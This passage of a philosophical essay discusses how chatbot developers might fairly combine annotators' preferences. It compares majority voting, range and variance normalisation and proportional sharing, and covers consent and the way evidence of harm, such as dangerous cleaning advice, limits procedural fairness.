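A developer could reply that the connection is unnecessary. If two people want the last concert ticket and toss a coin for it, the winner can take it without claiming to want it more. Similarly, the developer might say that the chatbot is blunt because users chose this fairly, and leave open whether bluntness makes them better off overall. Park and colleagues describe a method that would suit this position. Annotators report how strongly they favour each answer as a set of probabilities, and the developer combines the probabilities directly, without assuming that they relate to utility.

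This is a respectable justification, but fairness doesn't always select one procedure. Majority voting, range normalisation and variance normalisation all treat the eight users alike. Of the original four replies, range normalisation selects the blunt one with sources, while variance normalisation selects the gentle one, which also wins every majority contest. A developer who tried all three procedures and then announced the one that gave the preferred result would be acting unfairly. The developer should at least choose the procedure before seeing the labels, and be able to defend the choice to those who lose by it.

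Consent could help, but annotators who accept payment for labelling haven't consented on behalf of users. Users may have accepted the terms of service without knowing how the developer combines people's choices, or that it selected a method at all. Even someone who understood the procedure might reasonably refuse majority voting if she expected always to be in the minority.

She might accept a procedure that gives each side a share of the answers. In the goldfish example, a developer could train the chatbot to write each poem in proportion to the number of annotators who preferred it, and defend that split as fair without measuring anyone's pleasure. If the developer trained it to write the favoured poem almost every time, it would be much harder to argue that the three annotators who preferred the other poem had received a fair share.

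Sharing would be a terrible way to choose between safe and poisonous cleaning advice. So would a majority vote if 51 users found the safe advice boring and the other 49 were likely to follow the poisonous advice. The developer has good evidence about the harm, and a fair vote does not justify ignoring it. Someone who relies on a procedure therefore needs at least a rough belief about the stakes, to rule out such cases.

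The developer might also defend voting by saying that it usually leaves people better off. This may be true, but the justification then depends on the results of voting, so the developer needs either a reliable connection between votes and welfare or evidence of one.
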